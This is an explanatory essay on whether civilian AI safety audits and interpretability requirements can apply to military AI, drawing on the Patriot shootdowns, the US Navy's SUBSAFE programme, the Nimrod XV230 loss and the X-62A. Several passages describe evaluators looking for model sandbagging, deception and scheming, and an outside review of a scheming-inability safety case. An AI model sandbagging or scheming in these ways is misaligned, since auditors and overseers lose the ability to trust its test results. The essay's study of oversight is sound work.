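# Applying civilian AI safety audits and interpretability requirements to military AI

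## What civilian audits require and what military secrecy changes

A safety audit is a structured check of a system, or of the organisation responsible for it, against stated criteria, by people who did not build it. Regulators and buyers rely on such checks for airliners, medicines, food and company accounts. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, have begun to let outsiders examine their systems too. Researchers are also working on interpretability, which means understanding how a model produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. Armed forces are adopting the same AI technology, but it is less clear whether they can adopt the checks, because the design and record of a military system are often secret, an enemy may be looking for its faults, and sometimes the party that most wants to inspect it is a rival state.

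Airliner software can be compared with the software in a missile battery. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the airliner's failure limit from an objective of less than one accident in ten million flight hours for all the aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour). The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1B* grades failure conditions up to "catastrophic" and covers how to calculate their average probability per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data behind the figure. Test flights alone could not establish such a low rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Designers therefore argue from analysis as well as tests, and the regulator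 examines the argument.

The American Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft, using software to classify what its radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its inquiry that is a few pages long, but the full report is classified. The board found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The system ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned in training to trust the software. The board admitted that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootings. The public summary does not include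 a tolerable rate for firing on friendly aircraft.

The Patriot's faults were not always kept so secret. Outsiders have audited a Patriot battery's software and published their findings, although only after a fatal failure. In the 1991 Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, investigated at the request of a House subcommittee chairman. Its 1992 report, which The Register (2004) reprints in part, attributed the failure to a software problem in the battery's weapons control computer.

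### The parts of a civilian audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build frontier models, distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An auditor may do both, but first needs criteria to judge the results against. Aviation has its one-in-a-billion limit, while AI auditors have a mixture of company policies, recent laws and industry practice.

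The auditor must also have access to what the public cannot see, such as test logs, incident records and staff who will answer questions. The auditor must be independent too, which is hard to achieve. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns, and Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Some auditors are more independent than others. The General Accounting Office answered to Congress and was outside the Pentagon. The Defense Science Board's task force was independent of the Patriot programme, but it advised the head of the department that ran the programme, and its members included people from the defence contractors General Dynamics and SAIC.

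Some auditors can block a product before it is used. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and aviation regulators approve designs in advance. Financial auditors have less power, but they can refuse to sign a clean opinion. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues would let AI auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason. The two Patriot inquiries took place after the deaths and could only make recommendations.

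Civilian auditors do not publish everything. Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to receive a summary or redacted version, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators read the full text. A public summary of a classified Patriot report is consistent with that practice. The important questions are whether anyone outside the audited organisation holds the full version and who decided what to cut.

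Recent American commitments to AI auditing include only some of these parts. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies' own minimum standards for safety controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired a month before the standards are ready. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes California laws that address who counts as an auditor by creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

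### Failure rates and dangerous capabilities

People who check airliners and people who check AI models come from different traditions and define a good result differently.

Engineers of safety-critical systems identify a hazard, decide how often they can tolerate it given its severity, and then require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment is easy to neglect. The Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board judged it a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war, which had some 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. A sound safety case for heavy missile attacks would have done little to help a commander judge whether the system was safe in Iraq.

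*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) extends the idea to AI that British security bodies buy from outside suppliers. The supplier and customer together fill in a standard document, which becomes the "assurance case". Reviewers use it to judge whether the system does what the supplier claims and nothing it should not, whether it fits the deploying organisation's values, and whether it suits the particular use.

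Frontier AI evaluators start by testing the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank Royal United Services Institute, describes the main kinds of test. Evaluators check whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks or helping to develop biological weapons. They also look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage, try to break the model's safeguards, and measure how much it would help a malicious person with a real task.

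A general-purpose model has no fixed task or environment, so there is no obvious number of operating hours over which to calculate a failure rate. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a typical favourable finding is that evaluators worked for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An aviation regulator could not certify an aircraft on that basis, because the finding shows only that one search found no problem. The two traditions are nonetheless beginning to mix. AI developers now write documents they call safety cases, though critics argue that the laboratories have diluted the term. Armed forces will need both approaches, because a failure rate is useful for assessing a missile battery but much less so for a chatbot that summarises intelligence, and a weapon whose chain of decisions includes a language model needs both kinds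 of assessment.

### Access and the four assurance levels

An auditor's access to a model limits what the auditor can find. In Hurel and colleagues' definitions, black-box access means sending queries to a model and observing its outputs, with only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and often permission to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access means full access to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the model's internal activity as it runs, the training data and the development records.

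A determined black-box tester can provoke failures that a model would never report about itself, so *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) understates the method when it says that black-box evaluation mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. But a tester can try only so many inputs, and may mistake what caused an output. Deeper access also carries risks. Those listed by Hurel and colleagues include theft of the model, tampering and accidental exposure, and they generally grow as access deepens. Their framework leaves out government evaluators, who would be the most likely to audit a military system.

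Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and effort into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and readiness dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could establish | What could still escape them | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | About $300,000–600,000; achievable, with early pilots complete |
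| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, staff interviews, samples of logs and training data | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; whether the model under audit is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027, with investment |
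| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027, with investment |

The levels are best understood as degrees of distrust. At AAL-1 the auditors largely accept the company's statements, and by AAL-4 they assume that a well-funded organisation is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, leaving AAL-3 and AAL-4 as subjects for research.

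They also warn that an audit can be accurate but examine the wrong system. A developer may keep many versions of a model, including ones with different guardrails for a particular government agency, or copies on a customer's own computers. A favourable audit of the public product is then weak evidence about the military one. Even an identical model may behave differently once somebody gives it new tools, changes its instructions or relaxes a filter.

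### Interpretability, explanation and two kinds of verification

An explanation gives the user a reason for one output, but that reason may not reflect what the model computed. Suppose an air-defense battery's display showed that a radar track had been identified as a missile because of its speed and angle of descent. The crew could compare that reason with what they knew and perhaps object, even if the software had relied on something else. An auditor would want to see such explanations to judge whether operators have a real chance of catching a mistake, and to know how often the stated reason is the true one.

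Answering that last question requires interpretability, as does searching for behaviour that no test triggered. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, AAL-2 auditors use access to a model's internals to look for "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during a test, and AAL-3 auditors carry out interpretability research on all of a company's models. This is difficult in military settings because the most promising methods require the access that security officers are least willing to grant.

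"Verification" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Engineering verification checks that a system was built to its specification, while treaty verification checks that another state is keeping an agreement. A weapon could pass engineering verification and still break a treaty if the specification itself violates the treaty. In engineering verification, the builder normally wants to know the answer, so the inspector mainly guards against error. Treaty verification must also allow for the possibility that the host state might cheat or the inspectors might spy. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control when they describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade".

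### What changes for armed forces

Classification affects who can audit. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance still sees only the secrets that a particular task requires. Hurel and colleagues recommend the same principle for outside evaluators of commercial models, so it does not rule out auditing. But a defence ministry usually decides both who holds a clearance and what the task requires, so the organisation under audit can influence the audit's scope. The rule is also hard to reconcile with AAL-3, whose auditors may examine anything. Brundage and colleagues mention a compromise in which different auditors examine separate compartments. The Patriot shootings show the weakness of this compromise. The Defense Science Board found fault with the equipment by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and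 the battery's own software and operating rules. An auditor confined to the software might have missed most of these problems.

Publication carries a different risk when some readers want the system to fail. The board publicly reported that the Mode IV identification equipment had performed very poorly, which presumably interested hostile air forces. It added that the same fault had appeared in many training exercises and that it was puzzled why nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Secrecy would have kept this detail from the enemy, but it would also have shielded from criticism the people who had left the fault unfixed. AI companies face a milder version of this problem and already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons.

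Of the differences between civilian and military systems, the shortage of military data is the one better rules would do least to fix. Civil airliners fly the same kind of trip every day, in peacetime, and their operators report incidents. The Patriot's record in Iraq consisted of nine missile engagements in 30 days, with eight successes and one probable success. If all nine are counted as successes and treated as independent trials, a true failure rate as high as 28% would still be consistent with the record at 95% confidence. The next enemy may also use different missiles, in which case even that limit would no longer apply. Tests and simulations can add trials, but someone has to argue that they resemble the war in which the system will be used.

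Military criteria are also harder to write because some harm is the purpose of the system. A Patriot battery is meant to destroy incoming missiles, but if it holds fire to protect a friendly pilot, it may let a warhead through. The tolerable rate of mistaken shots therefore depends on the rate of missed missiles, and on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky. If the software had mistaken one in 4,000 friendly sorties for a missile, the batteries in Iraq would have faced about ten false targets, roughly as many as the real ones. Evaluations of frontier models face a similar problem. The ability to plan a cyberattack is a danger in a public product, but it may be the feature a military cyber unit wanted to buy. The auditor then has to check whether the model would use that ability only on proper orders and against the right target.

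Finally, the pressures that push companies towards audits barely affect armed forces. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms for audited models, customers to prefer them, and developers to want evidence of reasonable care in case they are sued. An army does not lose customers when its software fails, and it does not buy liability insurance. Its suppliers do compete for contracts, so it can still push for audits through procurement, and Brundage and colleagues recommend particularly strong audit requirements for systems in high-stakes fields such as health and defence. But the buyer has to know what to ask for, and Powell and Oswald found that government bodies often understand the technology less well than the companies selling it, and that suppliers can hold considerable bargaining power.

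### Who the audit is for

Secrecy obstructs some people more than others. A commander deciding whether to leave a battery on automatic can, in principle, read a classified audit, which can be franker than a public one. The commander's obstacles are narrower: the relevant finding may be in a compartment the commander can't access, the supplier may treat test results as a trade secret, or the audit may cover last year's software. The Patriot crews in 2003 had partly this kind of problem, because they needed to know when to trust the software less than they had been trained to.

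Legislators and the public want to know whether the armed forces are controlling the risk and spending money sensibly. A legislature can send its own auditor, as Congress did after Dhahran, and some of its members and staff can usually read secret material. The public sees only what remains after redaction. Readers of the 2005 summary can learn what the Defense Science Board concluded about the Patriot, but they cannot check the evidence, so they have to rely on the board's independence.

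A rival state is in the worst position because it cannot obtain a clearance, has every reason to suspect a summary written by the other side, and could use the full technical details in an attack. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and they suggest that AAL-4 may be needed for tasks such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety standards. AAL-4 involves surprise inspections, access to weights and training data, and interviews with staff at short notice. Few armed forces would open a weapons programme to a rival on those terms, so arms-control researchers look for ways to confirm a single fact about a system without disclosing anything else about it.

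## Safety audits in secret programmes before AI: American submarines and British aircraft

Armed forces were auditing secret machines long before they bought AI. The US Navy has certified its submarines against flooding since 1963 under its SUBSAFE programme, and had lost no certified submarine by 2003, when one of its admirals described the programme to Congress. Britain's Ministry of Defence began a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2001. Eighteen months after the ministry and its contractors finished the safety case, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In both countries the people who did the checks were allowed to see the machine and its records, so secrecy explains little of the difference in outcomes.

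### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people on board died, 17 of them civilians. The exact cause was never established, but in 2003 Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

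Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. They found 14% of those substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. One or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water, and salt spray short-circuited electrical parts, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. To surface, the crew had to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Moisture probably froze and blocked the air pipes, so the tanks emptied too slowly to offset the water coming in.

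The shipyard therefore had evidence of widespread bad joints before Thresher sailed. NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees ship design and upkeep, acknowledges that the Navy had no real doctrinal guide to submarine safety at the time. During the investigation, the Navy limited how deep any of its submarines could go. It created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking, and issued the certification criterion that December. It changed the criterion 37 times before turning it into a manual in 1974.

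### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE aims only to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will stay watertight and that the submarine can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE's managers do not consider whether the submarine will succeed in its mission.

Because the aim is narrow, engineers can draw a boundary around the structures, systems and components that watertightness and recovery depend on. The Navy calls this the certification boundary and maps it in "Boundary Books". Work inside it follows a procedure called re-entry control. Before anyone opens a pipe, for example, the paperwork must identify the job and the standard it has to meet, and the people who authorise, perform and certify the work must all sign. The Navy also inspects critical equipment inside the boundary at set intervals, because a part that was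 sound at launch may have corroded or worn.

SUBSAFE calls the signed records objective quality evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 paper that draws on SUBSAFE for ideas AI developers might use, defines the term as any statement of fact about quality that rests on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. Typical examples are weld forms, pressure-test results and approved departures from the standard. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy has no grounds to certify a submarine without such evidence, however skilled the workers or careful the job. The Navy will not certify even a sound weld if its form is missing. An auditor who arrives months later did not watch the welder and may be unable to reach the weld, so the record is often the best evidence left.

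SUBSAFE also differs from the airliner rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The Navy sets requirements and asks for proof that each submarine meets them, rather than calculating an acceptable rate of sinking. It uses probabilities mainly for new risks that its engineers understand poorly.

Auditors examine both the submarine and the organisations that work on it. A certification audit covers one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul. The auditors review the evidence for a planned sample of the work and inspect a sample of the installed equipment. A functional audit covers an organisation, which may be a shipyard, a contractor, an engineering office, part of the fleet or NAVSEA's own headquarters. The auditors review its procedures and watch some of its work in progress. The Navy needs both audits because a well-run yard can still do poor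 work on one submarine, and the sample checked on a submarine can miss signs that the yard is becoming careless.

### Who can say no

NAVSEA divides authority over a submarine among three offices. The programme manager builds or maintains the submarine and is responsible for its cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow any departure from them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs SUBSAFE and carries out the audits.

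Suppose a shipyard discovers that it has fitted a valve made of slightly the wrong alloy, and that replacing it would take two months. The programme manager has a reason to accept the valve but no power to waive the standard. Only the technical authority, which is not responsible for the schedule, can waive it, and only after identifying the risk. The safety office can check whether the yard's records support what the other two believe about the valve.

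All three then meet in front of a senior certifying official. The programme manager presents the evidence and attests that the submarine is fit for sea trials, and any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem. The official must also discuss dissenting opinions. Many of the designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials, which presumably gives them a personal reason to be careful. A further review follows the trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

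All of these offices are inside the Navy. The safety office is independent of the programme manager, but no civilian regulator signs the certificate. Secrecy has not stopped the Navy from explaining the system in public. Sullivan told Congress who signs what and how the audits work without disclosing how deep any submarine can dive. Armed forces could also explain how they audit AI while keeping the results classified.

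### The loss record

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified, but it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

Sullivan counts Scorpion separately because it lacked SUBSAFE certification and because the evidence indicates that it sank for reasons the programme would not have addressed. The second reason is weaker, since the cause of the sinking remains unknown. It is fair to exclude Scorpion from a claim about certified submarines, but the submarine was still at sea without certification five years after the Navy created SUBSAFE, and a safety programme cannot protect submarines it has not yet reached. An armed force that audited its new AI systems but exempted the old ones would leave the old ones unprotected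 in the same way.

Even with Scorpion included, one loss in 40 years is a large improvement. SUBSAFE probably did not cause all of it, because the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and the Navy kept no uncertified fleet for comparison. The figures also come from an officer who helped run the programme. Still, a navy could not easily hide the loss of a submarine and its crew, so the count is more trustworthy than most safety statistics that organisations publish about themselves.

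Events in the 1980s provide better evidence about the audits themselves. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole programme, and in September 1985 it made the safety office an independent organisation within its submarine directorate. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed. The Navy's chief engineer appointed a senior group to investigate, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent. They had begun to treat standards as goals and had grown lax about tracking each submarine's configuration.

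The Navy thus caught the decline before it led to the loss of a submarine. But the safety record is hard to credit to the split of authority, because the safety office became independent only in 1985, and the Navy had lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before that either. The split may well have helped, since the office's own audits exposed some of the trouble, but it is impossible to tell how much from the loss record.

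Complacency remains the danger in a programme with so few accidents that people can forget why it exists. To counter it, NAVSEA holds annual training in which staff watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

### Columbia

NASA was studying SUBSAFE before it lost the shuttle Columbia. NASA and the US Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, and a NASA team spent the rest of that year examining the submarine programme, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). The *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), dated 20 December, includes a plan for the team to observe a SUBSAFE certification audit. Forty NAVSEA staff spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center in January 2003. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

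The board that investigated the accident compared NASA with SUBSAFE in its report that August, and drew mainly on SUBSAFE's division of authority. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, but not for cost or schedule. In October the House Science Committee heard from Sullivan and from Admiral Bowman, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (Bowman, 2003) describes that programme's safety culture.

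By then the Navy and NASA were also completing an agreement to take part in each other's functional audits. A similar arrangement could suit secret AI programmes, because an auditor from another agency can hold a clearance without depending on the audited programme for a career. It would not satisfy a sceptic who distrusts the whole government, but it would be more independent than an audit by another office in the same agency.

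### Nimrod XV230

Three years after the Columbia hearings, Britain lost a Nimrod aircraft in an accident with many of the same causes. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident for the British government, lists 12 parallels with the loss of the shuttle in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), including outsourcing, budget cuts, "PowerPoint engineering" and optimism caused by earlier success.

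The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230 was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan and had recently refuelled from a tanker when its crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay. They turned towards Kandahar airfield and followed their emergency drills, but about six minutes after the warning the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode.

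Most likely, fuel overflowed during the refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay near the wing root. A duct in that bay carried air from the engines at about 400 degrees. Designers had created the hazard in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended its use with a supplementary cooling system in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

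### How the safety case went wrong

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001, lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, gives the sequence of events.

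BAE Systems, which had inherited the design from the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It was supposed to identify and assess each way the aircraft could suffer a catastrophe, but it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work.

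When the company handed over its work at meetings in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified what that role involved, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

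The customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft within the ministry. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case with too little supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully either. It also did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. As a result, although one company's role was described as "independent", nobody had a clear duty to try to prove the safety case wrong. After signing, the team took on the third phase, settling the outstanding hazards itself, and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

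The document also contained factual errors that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* now lists them as a warning:

- The safety case credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system. It had neither.
- It described the hot-air duct as in use only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply the extra cooling.
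- It relied on insulation around the hot pipes, but there were gaps in the insulation, some sections had none, and some of the rest was in poor condition.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had one a fortnight.

Few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew the safety case existed, and none had helped to write it. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site at Chadderton, near Manchester. Military classification had little to do with this, since the people with the relevant knowledge worked for the same air force that needed the safety case.

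The Authority also points out that quite possibly nothing on XV230 broke. The duct and the valve through which the fuel probably escaped both worked as designed. A check that the aircraft matched its drawings might have passed it. To find the danger, someone had to ask where overflowing fuel would go and what it would touch. SUBSAFE covers design as well as construction, but its audits are strongest when the design is right and the concern is whether the shipyard followed it.

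### The review and the new regulator

The defence secretary ordered the review in December 2007, and the government published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. Haddon-Cave could have been more independent, since he had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and had some staff on loan from the ministry. He still called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work on it would have prevented the accident. His summary singles out ten people for significant criticism, including the managers who handled the safety case and two successive chiefs of defence logistics.

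Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. They had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and did not act on it adequately. Money also mattered, and a chapter on the ministry's finances in *The Nimrod Review* describes a defence logistics organisation whose main concerns had become reorganisation and cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE Systems replies that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ promises to learn from the report. Uncertainty about the fuel source does little to excuse the safety case, which was wrong about fire protection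 in that bay wherever the fuel came from.

Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally as in the Nimrod's. The documents were too long, outside consultants wrote many of them without ever having examined the aircraft, and audits tended to look at the process rather than the substance. A witness at an earlier inquiry into a rail crash had complained about auditors who followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

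In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", shortening them and bringing them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended independent regulation and auditing. The two recommendations are compatible because the people who know the aircraft should write the safety argument and people independent of them should challenge it. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a statement issued that December.

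The most important change was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It opened in April 2010 and issued its rules in August 2011, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy. The Authority regulates every aircraft on the UK military register, crewed or remotely piloted, under powers from the defence secretary. It is therefore part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft. Its *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for each air system. The Authority wants a single case that covers a military aircraft as its jobs change, whereas civil aviation can divide the argument between manufacturer, maintenance company and airline because airliners operate in stable, well-understood conditions.

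The new regulator's own audits later found that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially while the ministry was buying a new aircraft. Too many safety cases contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim of safety. The regulator commissioned outside research, accepted the recommendations in 2016 and rewrote its guidance. In November of that year, the RAF effectively grounded its six E-3D Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection revealed electrical faults. Aerossurance cited the Sentry's problems in questioning how much had changed since 2006, although the RAF had at least acted on what the inspection found.

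### What made the difference

| | SUBSAFE | Nimrod safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Flooding and recovery | Potentially catastrophic hazards across the aircraft |
| Source of the evidence | Signed records made as the work was done | Mostly a retrospective study of an old design |
| Main checker | A separate office within the Navy | A private company, QinetiQ |
| Missing evidence | Blocks certification | Did not prevent sign-off |
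| Operators' part | The fleet keeps records and undergoes audits | Little or none |

Auditors with security clearance can evidently work on classified programmes. SUBSAFE auditors inspect submarines whose details are secret, and they visit private contractors as well as naval yards. In the Nimrod's case, QinetiQ could have read the reports but did not, so access was not the obstacle.

QinetiQ was a separate company, but it did less to challenge the Nimrod's safety case than the Navy's internal office did to challenge the submarine yards. Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an audit independent, particularly when the firm's duties are vague and the customer wants the work finished. Brundage and colleagues' warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients applies strongly to defence, where there may be only one client. Before hiring an auditor for a military AI system, a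 ministry should decide what the auditor must examine, whether it can withhold approval, and who will read the findings if they are bad.

Two cases are too few to show how much each feature mattered. SUBSAFE had the easier task because it deals with one kind of disaster and could collect evidence on new submarines from the start, while the Nimrod safety case relied on reconstructing decisions made decades earlier. Neither case is a hard test of military honesty, because both machines endangered the armed forces' own people, which gave commanders a strong reason to want to know about faults. The Nimrod shows that even this concern does not guarantee a careful audit. If a targeting system misidentifies people, the victims may be foreign civilians, so the service that operates it has less to lose from a weak audit.

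### Where the analogy with AI stops

SUBSAFE relies on submarine hulls changing slowly and failing in ways that engineers understand. Engineers can identify the valves and pipes that keep the sea out, so they can draw a boundary around them and control the work inside it. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has no equivalent boundary. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so retraining an air-defence model to recognise a new drone may also change how it classifies airliners. The Navy can concentrate its tests on the system that a pipe repair disturbed, but an auditor has no such reliable guide to what needs testing again after a supplier retrains a model. The supplier may also retrain it many times between two overhauls of a submarine.

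Records are also less informative for AI than for submarines. A weld form is useful because engineers know what a good weld is and what pressure does to a bad one. An AI developer could document training just as thoroughly, with signatures for the data, the settings and every later change. An auditor could then usefully confirm that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. But there is no standard for what an individual weight should be, so a model with complete records could still behave badly.

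Random sampling is also less useful for testing an AI model than for testing a submarine's joints. If the shipyard had picked Thresher's 145 joints at random, the result would imply, at 95% confidence, that between about 270 and 610 of the 3,000 joints were bad. The estimate works because the joints are alike and the sea pushes on all of them in the same way. A model's possible inputs are far more varied, and an enemy can search for the ones that fool it. A 97% pass rate on a random sample is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform against an enemy who uses only the kinds of input it fails on.

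SUBSAFE already covers some software. The Navy adapted the programme for the fly-by-wire controls of the Seawolf and Virginia classes, in which a computer sits between the helm and the rudder. Programmers write that kind of software to a specification, though, and an inspector can check the code against it. Even conventional software has been a problem for safety cases elsewhere. Britain's workplace safety regulator identified poor treatment of software as a common weakness in bad safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority repeats the regulator's findings in its manual.

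The Nimrod's institutional failures carry over to AI more easily than SUBSAFE's engineering methods, because any organisation can assume its product is safe and write the argument afterwards. AI developers have begun to invite outside criticism of their safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found important gaps when they judged the argument by the rigour that the deployment decision required, and attributed them to the field's immaturity rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. They expect outside review to counter confirmation bias and conflicting incentives, much the same weaknesses that Haddon-Cave found among the Nimrod's contractors and managers.

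The reviewers also worry that published criticism will make developers less willing to share their safety cases. A classified review would spare a defence ministry public criticism and might make its suppliers more candid, but the public would have to rely on the ministry's account of what the reviewers found. In the Nimrod case, a minister ordered an inquiry after 14 deaths and the government published the result, which is how Britain learned that the aircraft's independent adviser had not read the reports.

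## The X-62A: a fighter jet flown by machine learning under flight-safety rules

Engineers can put a SUBSAFE-style certification boundary around a neural network, though not inside it. The US Air Force has done this with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that machine-learning programs have flown since December 2022. Older, conventional software monitors the aircraft and disconnects the learned program if the jet comes too close to any of more than 200 limits. The Air Force could therefore fly uncertified programs, change them between flights and send them into mock dogfights against a human pilot.

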